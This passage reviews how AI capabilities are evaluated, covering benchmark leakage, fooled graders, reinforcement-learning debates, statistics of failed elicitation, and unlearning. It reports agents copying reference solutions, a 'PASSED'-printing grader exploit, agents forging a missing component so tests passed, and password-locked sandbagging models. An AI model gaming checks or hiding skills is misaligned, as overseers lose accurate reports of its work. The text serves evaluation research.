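Writing new tasks avoids some of these problems. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the DeepSWE benchmark has 113 tasks written from scratch, with solutions that were never added to the public projects. Agents attempt them without internet access. But scores also fell when a later benchmark, MaxxBench, changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without a control like the one for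 GPT-5.4-mini, it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from overfitting to the original tasks and how much from the changed tasks being harder.

A model may also remember the hidden tests. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Choral ranges are fairly standard, so the model might have inferred them. Comparing it with an older model, Kimi K3, gives a rough check on this. An automatic judge found that, while solving tasks, the newer model stated hidden rules of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks and the older one in 1 of 63. The newer model may be somewhat better at guessing, but the difference would be hard to explain by guessing alone.

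### Help from the prompt, the tools or the grader

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark was repaired. Before the repair, a leading model copied the reference solutions word for word from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

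About a third of the successes therefore disappeared. The model hadn't needed to copy for the other two-thirds, though it may have remembered some of those fixes. Some results also change whenever an agent repeats a task. A separate repair of the same benchmark, which blocked such leaks, gives an idea of how many. Afterward, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The two numbers would be much closer if the changes were due to chance alone.

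Instructions can give away an answer without any copying. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 22 tasks whose instructions revealed part of the solution or the tests. The instructions for one task identified the block of code to change and the function it was in. The new version describes only how the program should behave, so the agent has to find the code to change itself.

Faulty grading can count a wrong solution as a success. In one task, the tests checked only how a new storage feature handled errors, so a function that always returned "false" could pass. The original benchmark also ran its tests in the workspace the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Similarly, when the agents Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling couldn't download a software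 component, they sometimes forged one, and the solution passed in their own workspace but failed in a clean copy.

A grader needs its own controls. On the 642 tasks that remain, the reference solution always passes and an empty solution always fails. The empty solution is a rather weak negative control, because real mistakes usually look more like a correct solution than an empty one. Plausible but wrong solutions would be a better test.

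Claude Opus 5 still solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks with the internet blocked, so its success doesn't depend on looking up the answers. It could still be remembering them, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, because the public fixes are older than the models. Part of the rise in scores comes from fixing tests that had rejected correct work.

Even fair tests measure only part of what people want from a programmer. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked project maintainers to review code changes that five models had written and that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these changes. Because maintainers sometimes reject good work too, METR adjusted for how often they accepted the original human solutions. Passing the tests is good evidence that a model can write code that passes tests, but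 weaker evidence that it can do the maintainer's job.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to bring out a skill, for instance when they suspect that earlier training has suppressed it. If the model then succeeds, the fine-tuning may have taught it the skill. That possibility is obvious when the training examples contain worked solutions. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The trained version solved clearly more problems, however many attempts the two models were given. Its success doesn't show that the original model could already solve all of those problems.

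The control for this is to give the same training to models that lack the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training produces success in nine out of ten models that already have the skill and in six out of ten that don't. Success is then only 1.5 times as likely in a model that already had the skill, so it is weak evidence that the skill was there before training. If the training almost never worked on models without the skill, the same success would be strong evidence.

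A suitable control model is hard to find. It should match the model under test in everything except the skill, since a generally weaker model may fail only because it learns more slowly. The ideal control would be a second model trained from scratch in the same way but without any material on the subject, which costs about as much as training the original. A cheaper precaution is to keep the skill out of the fine-tuning examples. For instance, training a model to answer cooking questions politely couldn't teach it organic chemistry.

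Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, ran something close to the control on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. One network had been pre-trained on a set dominated by a few digits, and the other had random weights. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a reward more likely. The share of images classified correctly within *k* tries eventually shrank for the pre-trained network but not for the other.

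The experiment tested whether early training interferes with later learning, and it provides little evidence about what the untrained network learned. A program that guesses one of ten digits at random has a 99.5% chance of being right at least once in 50 tries, so a network can have excellent coverage before it has learned anything.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question has caused a long dispute about reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark right or wrong. The models' scores rise sharply, which many people took to mean the models had learned new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with their trained versions over many tries. If training had only made existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with enough tries.

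These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B and a commonly used training method, on 821 held-out competition problems from Omni-MATH and on the easier MATH500:

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
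| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, training nearly tripled the model's score with one try per problem, but the base model scored higher with 256 tries, and its lead grew as training continued. On Minerva, another benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once in 1,024 tries, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

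Luck might have helped the base models, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that the model could occasionally answer without showing reasoning, and found a similar pattern on the rest. Results also looked similar in programming, where guessing is much harder. In a listed range of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model never solved.

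They conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets an upper limit. Their results fit the first claim better than the second. After about 150 training steps, models trained with three of the six methods they compared solved more Omni-MATH problems than the base model when given 256 tries per problem, though by at most five problems.

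Dragoi and colleagues reply that success after hundreds of tries is the wrong measure. On mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% in at least a fifth of its tries, and the best trained version solved 33.6%. When they required success in four-fifths of the tries, the base model solved 1.1% and the trained version 23.3%. If capability requires reliability, that is a large gain. But Yue and colleagues could accept these figures, since they never denied that training makes success more frequent.

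*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; the lead author is a different Chen) presents a more direct challenge. In a typical set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If its true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it is already practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 tries, so more training on that problem can't improve its score on that measure, called pass@256. The extra training can, however, lower pass@256 on other problems by making the model's outputs less varied. On two difficult benchmarks, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data raised the single-try score from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

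The total can therefore fall even when a model makes real gains. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

This is good evidence against treating the base model's measured score as a ceiling, but it doesn't show that the new successes were impossible before. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, there is a 77% chance that 256 tries will all fail. Raising the rate to one in 100 gives a 92% chance of at least one success, and the problem appears to go from unsolvable to solvable. Running the base model for another 256 tries, without any training, would show how many of the "unsolvable" problems it had failed only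 by chance.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the two sides look less opposed. A long problem requires many correct steps, and the probabilities of getting each one right multiply. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model could already do each step, but to its users, solving the whole problem is a new ability.

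Studies of the models' internal workings haven't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training had changed the model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two papers examined different things in different models, so both findings may be right.

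The answer probably depends on what the base model can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training mostly improves skills the base model already has, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Nguyen and colleagues add that training on hard problems expands what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget easier ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the final score and which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer can.

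Sampling gives almost every solution some probability, so the question of whether a model had an ability at all is useful only when it specifies a number of tries. A tester can check, for example, whether the base model solves a problem within 256 tries and the trained one usually solves it in one. This is also more informative for a safety evaluator, because an attacker can benefit from 256 tries only with a reliable way to check the results.

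### Successes that nearly settle the question

A computer-checked proof of a previously unproved theorem is nearly conclusive evidence that a model can prove difficult theorems. Almost every random sequence of steps is invalid, there was no published proof to remember, and the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and publish the prompts so readers can check whether a mathematician supplied the main idea. If the model needed thousands of attempts and a search program, the ability belongs to that whole system.

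A working fix for a software bug first reported after the model's training is also strong evidence, if the agent had no access to the fix and the tests ran in a clean workspace. This evidence is a little weaker than the proof because tests can miss mistakes. A correct answer to a public multiple-choice question is far weaker evidence, even if the model scores 98% on the whole test, as ERNIE did on OpenBookQA.

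To claim that a model can do such work reliably, a tester also needs to try it on many new problems of the same kind and count every attempt, including failures.

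## What does a failure to find a capability prove?

A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the test may not have brought it out. The more often the same test brings out the skill in models that have it, the more strongly a failure suggests that the skill is missing. Similarly, an empty search with a metal detector is good evidence that there is no coin if the detector finds nine in ten buried coins, but almost no evidence if it finds one in 100.

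Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a testing procedure succeeds if the model has the capability, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model doesn't. After *n* independent failures, the likelihood ratio for presence against absence is

$$\left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n$$

Suppose the model can't succeed by luck, so *q*₀ is zero, and the procedure fails ten times. If *q*₁ is 0.3, the ratio is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, which favours absence by about 35 to 1. If *q*₁ is 0.01, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, which favours absence by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should give the model a 3% chance of having the capability in the first case and a 47% chance in the second. When *q*₁ is 0.01, it takes about 355 failures to provide as much evidence as ten failures do when *q*₁ is 0.3.

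A failed search is weak evidence of safety if *q*₀ is nearly as high as *q*₁. Kaur imagines red-team campaigns, in which testers act as attackers, that succeed against 90% of dangerous models (*q*₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (*q*₀). One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1. If dangerous models responded unsafely to one prompt in 1,000 on a fixed list, and acceptable models half as often, it would take about 4,400 clean results to match that. But if the campaigns also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns favour safety by less than 8 to 1. The attack success rate against dangerous models, which testers often report by itself, is 90% in both cases.

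### Testing the test on a model that has the skill

A tester can't measure *q*₁ on the model under test, because nobody yet knows whether that model has the capability. The tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and must count how often the procedure succeeds on it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

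A few controls give only a rough estimate of a procedure's success rate. If the procedure succeeds on all ten control models, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. One failure on the target would then favour the capability being absent by at least about 4 to 1, provided the target resembles the controls.

That proviso is hard to satisfy. Researchers often make controls by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, 2025) tested several ways of recovering hidden skills from models of this general kind. Better prompts worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. A tester who estimated prompting's success rate from the multiple-choice controls would have greatly overestimated it for programming.

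How the skill was hidden also matters. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted a model's internal activity along one direction to match an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost score. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so the control could cover a different subject from the target. But prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each hid skills along a different direction. A control locked by fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to a model trained by reinforcement learning to underperform, or to one whose skill nobody hid but that needs an unusual prompt.

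The chance of a bad control limits what any number of failures can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the procedure wouldn't work on the target at all, even if the target had the capability. Ten failures at *q*₁ = 0.3 then favour absence by 8 to 1 instead of 35 to 1, and even a million failures would favour it by at most 10 to 1. Laboratory error limits the value of a DNA match in the same way. Once the control is the main source of doubt, a second procedure that works differently is more useful than repeating the first.

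### When ten tests count as one

The formula assumes independent failures, and repeated samples from one prompt usually aren't independent. Suppose that, for a model with the capability, 30% of suitable prompts always bring it out and the other 70% never do. Ten failures on ten randomly chosen prompts favour absence by 35 to 1, but ten failures on a single randomly chosen prompt favour it by only 1.4 to 1, because a model with the capability would still have a 70% chance of failing all ten times.

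Real cases lie between these extremes. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts of AdvBench would be worth about 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they would be worth about 153. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

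Kaur counts 100 messages from a skilled attacker as one trial if each message is adapted to the last reply. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Counting the messages as 100 trials would make the evidence of safety look far stronger than it is.

Published results often leave it unclear whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce harmful responses, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not how often a single response, which is what a user receives, is harmful.

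### "Cannot" and "rarely does"

If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be above zero. As with a rarely sampled passage, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medical statisticians have used this "rule of three" since the 1980s for side effects that no patient in a study has suffered. After 1,000 trials without an event, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 events in a million uses. A higher rate would have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such tests, but this doesn't mean that 3,000 events are likely. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without an event.

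The table gives Kaur's figures for a range of true rates. The last column is the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high.

| True rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Trials needed to keep that chance below 5% | Clean trials for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
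| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what a laboratory could afford. No benchmark within that limit can provide a tenfold shift for a behaviour as rare as the one in the last row. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop enlarging benchmarks for such behaviours and look for other kinds of evidence.

No number of clean trials reduces the bound to zero, so sampling can support the claim that a model rarely does something but can't by itself prove that it cannot. Kaur also claims that a clean result, however many trials it includes, is almost no evidence about whether a model is incapable under every method of elicitation. This is true for ordinary prompts that would seldom reveal the capability anyway, but not for a procedure that nearly always succeeds on good positive controls, because its failures are informative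 by Kaur's own formula.

The rule also covers only inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. On a standard similarity measure, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real messages. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble the messages attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' messages to compare them with.

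### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

The rule of three treats every clean result alike, although some prompts come much closer than others to producing the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference by estimating the probability that each prompt in a small test produces the behaviour, either from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many responses. They then use these estimates to predict the highest probability for any prompt in a much larger collection.

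Their method relies on a regular pattern in the highest scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts typically has a one in 10⁶ chance of causing the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. Using ten times as many prompts cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 would cause the behaviour about once in 60 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues take logarithms twice, fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

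They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been off by much more, though mostly for very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

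Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, though real attackers do. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of prompts they had tested, whereas companies handle billions of requests a day. Within those limits, the method can warn that a behavior absent from the test is likely to appear with more prompts, which a count of zero can't do. A low forecast is weaker evidence that the model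 is safe, because a new kind of prompt may not follow the old pattern.

### How much elicitation changes the score

Evaluators call the rise in a model's score from better elicitation the elicitation gap. Recent measurements range from almost nothing to a sevenfold change.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits how many tokens a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports results for cybersecurity tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a task of about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing a task of about 14 hours. The fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in line with the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A small budget therefore cuts off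 the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an illustration in which a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If a positive control had those rates, ten failures by the target would favour absence of the capability by 1.7 to 1 at the smaller budget and 35 to 1 at the larger.

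McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models well beyond the budgets that published evaluations usually allow. These are the average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Extended budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
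| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, even several hundred times the usual budget made almost no difference.

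A model's scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and controls what happens after each step, can matter as much as the budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same research and file-reading tasks with three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, which could explain part of the gap.

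METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for the products programmers use over METR's own scaffolds. Some sceptics had expected the products to do better, though METR's earlier tests had suggested otherwise. When METR resampled its results for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code came out ahead of METR's simple scaffold 50.7% of the time. OpenAI's Codex came out ahead with GPT-5 only 14.5% of the time. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed the length of task it could complete. METR suggests that these products suit work in which a person checks in regularly, whereas its tests leave the model to work alone.

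Because the gap varies this much, nobody can correct an old score by adding a standard allowance for poor elicitation. To interpret a failure, readers need to know which model the tester used and how they used it.

### What academic papers leave out

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) checked how often academic papers provide that information. The researchers collected 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used an AI model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or education. They also coded a sample by hand to check the AI model's classifications.

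The best model in each paper trailed the best one available when the test took place by a median of 10.45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores and puts GPT-5 at 150. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that undated tests were run 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. The median was 3.52 among the 746 papers in this analysis that gave a date. The typical paper was behind under every assumption they tried, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

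Missing details about elicitation are easier to count. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and these are the shares that gave each detail:

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

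An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor or policymaker may therefore read a paper that tested GPT-4o mini without tools as showing that AI can't diagnose patients.

The audit doesn't show that such findings are wrong, because nobody reran the tests on better models. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't find that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones (−0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20), although they had expected to. Old models may still explain particular failures, but the audit gives no reason to think they explain negative findings as a group.

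Companies' own reports are also incomplete. In a preliminary review of nine model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between trials.

### Can anyone show that a capability is absent?

These results invite the objection that if a better prompt or a larger budget might always succeed, a critic can dismiss any failure, and nobody can ever establish that a model lacks a capability. Kaur rejects a related view, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, as an overcorrection, because a test in which a behaviour never appears can still be strong evidence that the behaviour isn't common.

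Testers can limit their claim to a stated amount of effort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends considering the skills, knowledge and computing power that different attackers would have. Testers can't check that no prompt will ever make a model write a working exploit, but they can check that a novice with $1,000 can't get one, by spending more than that and using better methods than a novice would know. The cost may be manageable, since AISI's cybersecurity runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. Testers have to repeat the work as computing gets cheaper and people share better prompts, because the claim goes out of date.

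*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends that evaluators elicit capabilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective" and record every change they make to the procedure. It also warns that tuning the elicitation procedure to the test makes the model look more capable than it is. In the formula, extra elicitation can raise *q*₀ as well as *q*₁. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, so they counted a task as reliably within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two of five runs.

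Another answer is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. McFadyen and colleagues treat remaining growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, but all ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Too small a budget could therefore explain a failure on the cybersecurity tasks, but is unlikely to explain one on HealthBench.

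A flat curve can still mislead. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only completed attacks would have seen a score of zero at every smaller budget and might have concluded that more tokens wouldn't help. Counting how many of the attack's 32 stages a model completes makes this mistake less likely. McFadyen and colleagues also stress that a plateau applies only to the scaffold and tools that produced it. The same limitation applies to optstop, an AISI tool that ends a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

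These answers work for claims about a stated level of effort, but not for a claim that no method could ever succeed. When evaluators need more assurance than their tests can give, they need other evidence. METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk in the areas it examined if trends held over the following six months. It relied partly on its own tests, on reading the model's reasoning, and on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities, training and elicitation. OpenAI knows far more than an outside tester about what the model can do after further training, but it also has an interest in a finding of low risk.

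## Can training hide a text or a skill from sampling?

Developers often train a model to stop doing something. If the model then fails to produce a text or solve a problem, the training may have removed the text or skill from the weights or only made it harder to bring out. Researchers have studied this mostly in cases where they knew beforehand what the model contained.

### What chat training hides

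Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as a base model and as a chatbot made from it by instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the same books each version reproduced. Their coverage measure counts matches as short as five words, so it includes many accidental ones. Coverage was as high as 92.0% in the base model but only 10.5% to 24.5% in the chatbot. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Haruki Murakami's novels raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern held for two French novels, even though all the fine-tuning text was in English.

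The chatbot's lowest score was about the same as the 11.1% that other fine-tuned models averaged by accident when given summaries of the wrong books. Someone who tested only the chatbot might have concluded that it had memorized almost nothing. A low score from a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence against memorization.

The size of the recovery is less certain, because fine-tuning on novels also makes accidental matches more common. Long runs are firmer evidence. The longest matching stretch in the base model was 2,680 words, though it may combine overlapping matches from several completions, as the longest stretches for other models do. But for GPT-4o, every combined stretch of more than 1,600 words came with a run of at least 327 words in a single completion. GPT-4o's long runs appeared only after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning text didn't include the books they matched.

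A filter can also keep a memorized text out of the outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response to prompts about well-known books, with a code reading "RECITATION" and the book's title. These empty responses probably indicate memorization, since the model must have started to write something that triggered the filter.

### Does an unlearned fact come back?

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular material from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that intervene only while the model runs, for example by altering the prompt. The second kind leaves the material in the weights, so only the first kind can remove it, and someone has to test whether it has.

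One can test whether a model has forgotten material by briefly retraining it on that material and checking whether the knowledge returns. But retraining can also teach the material from scratch. *BLADE* (2026) describes such a test, which fine-tunes the model on the set it was supposed to forget, so the model would relearn some of that set even if unlearning had worked perfectly.

Retraining on only a few examples makes it less likely that the model is learning the material anew instead of recovering it. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 samples of forgotten material raised a model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions from 26% to 63%. A model with extra protection against relearning reached only 36%. Sixty samples probably can't teach a whole subject, so much of the rise to 63% was probably recovery. Finding out how much would require retraining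 a model that had never known the material on the same samples.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid reteaching by testing facts that the retraining never mentions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose facts that are independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
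3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model answers the held-out questions correctly after retraining, the retraining can't have supplied the answers, so the weights must still have contained them. Retraining can bring them back because the unlearning method suppressed all the facts together, so reversing the suppression for some facts tends to reverse it for the others.

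Deeb and Roger also define what complete removal would mean. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, *θ* the weights before unlearning and *U*(*θ*) the weights afterwards. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949 instead, a model that had really forgotten it would have had no predictably different weights.

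One study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the final test. The questions covered dates of twentieth-century events, general exam subjects and hazardous knowledge. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25%, which is 42% of the original accuracy. In that case, after correcting for guessing, 88% would mean that about 79% of the knowledge had survived.

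For a negative control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, slightly better than guessing. For a positive control, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them, so the facts had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. One correct answer is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely from a model that still holds the facts as from one that never did, but a score of 83% over a whole test leaves little doubt that the model holds them.

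Two of three ordinary unlearning methods, when applied to birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning, left a recovery rate below 35%, which may reflect little more than guessing. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does. If so, tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it forget them will overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

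### Newer results on unlearning

Some of the strongest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from retraining models on unrelated text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model that had been through RMU, a common unlearning method that Deeb and Roger also tested. Retraining it on ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities, though those examples can hardly have taught it anything about the subject it was meant to forget.

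Newer methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's held-out design and compares models that had forgotten equally much before retraining. Otherwise, a method that had removed less could appear more resistant because there was less to regain. An added technique consistently reduced how much the models regained, but didn't prevent recovery altogether.

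Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that it fails to regain knowledge when retrained. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The versions treated with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, so a tester who looked only at recovery would have ranked them among the best. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that six methods tended either to leave knowledge that could be revived by emphasizing keywords in the prompt, or to do too much damage to the model.

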